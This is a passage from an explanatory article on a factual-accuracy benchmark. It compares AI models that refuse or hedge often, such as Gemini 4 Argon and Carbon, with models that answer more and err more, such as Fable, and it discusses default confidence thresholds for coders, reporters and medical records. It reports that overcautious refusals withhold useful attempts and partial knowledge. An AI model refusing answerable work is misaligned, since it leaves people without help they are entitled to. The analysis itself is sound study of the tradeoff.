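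Frequent refusals can also be unhelpful when wrong answers are easy to detect. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the October test, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. A programmer who can test doubtful code would usually prefer an attempt to a refusal. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly noted when it launched the benchmark that attempts which may fail can still be useful in tasks such as coding. A refusal can also leave out useful partial knowledge, such as an answer of "about 25" for someone who needs only a rough heating value for coke.

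In other work, a cautious model is more useful. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more may serve journalists better than one that always answers. On the October questions, excluding partly right answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. A reporter who couldn't tell which of Fable's answers were wrong would have to check about 90 answers to find the 22 errors.

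An adjustable threshold would suit both the programmer and the reporter, but developers would still have to choose a default, and many people would never change it. The safest default depends on the product. A research assistant that shows its sources can reasonably give a doubtful answer with a warning, but a system that enters figures into medical records without review should leave the field blank when it is unsure.
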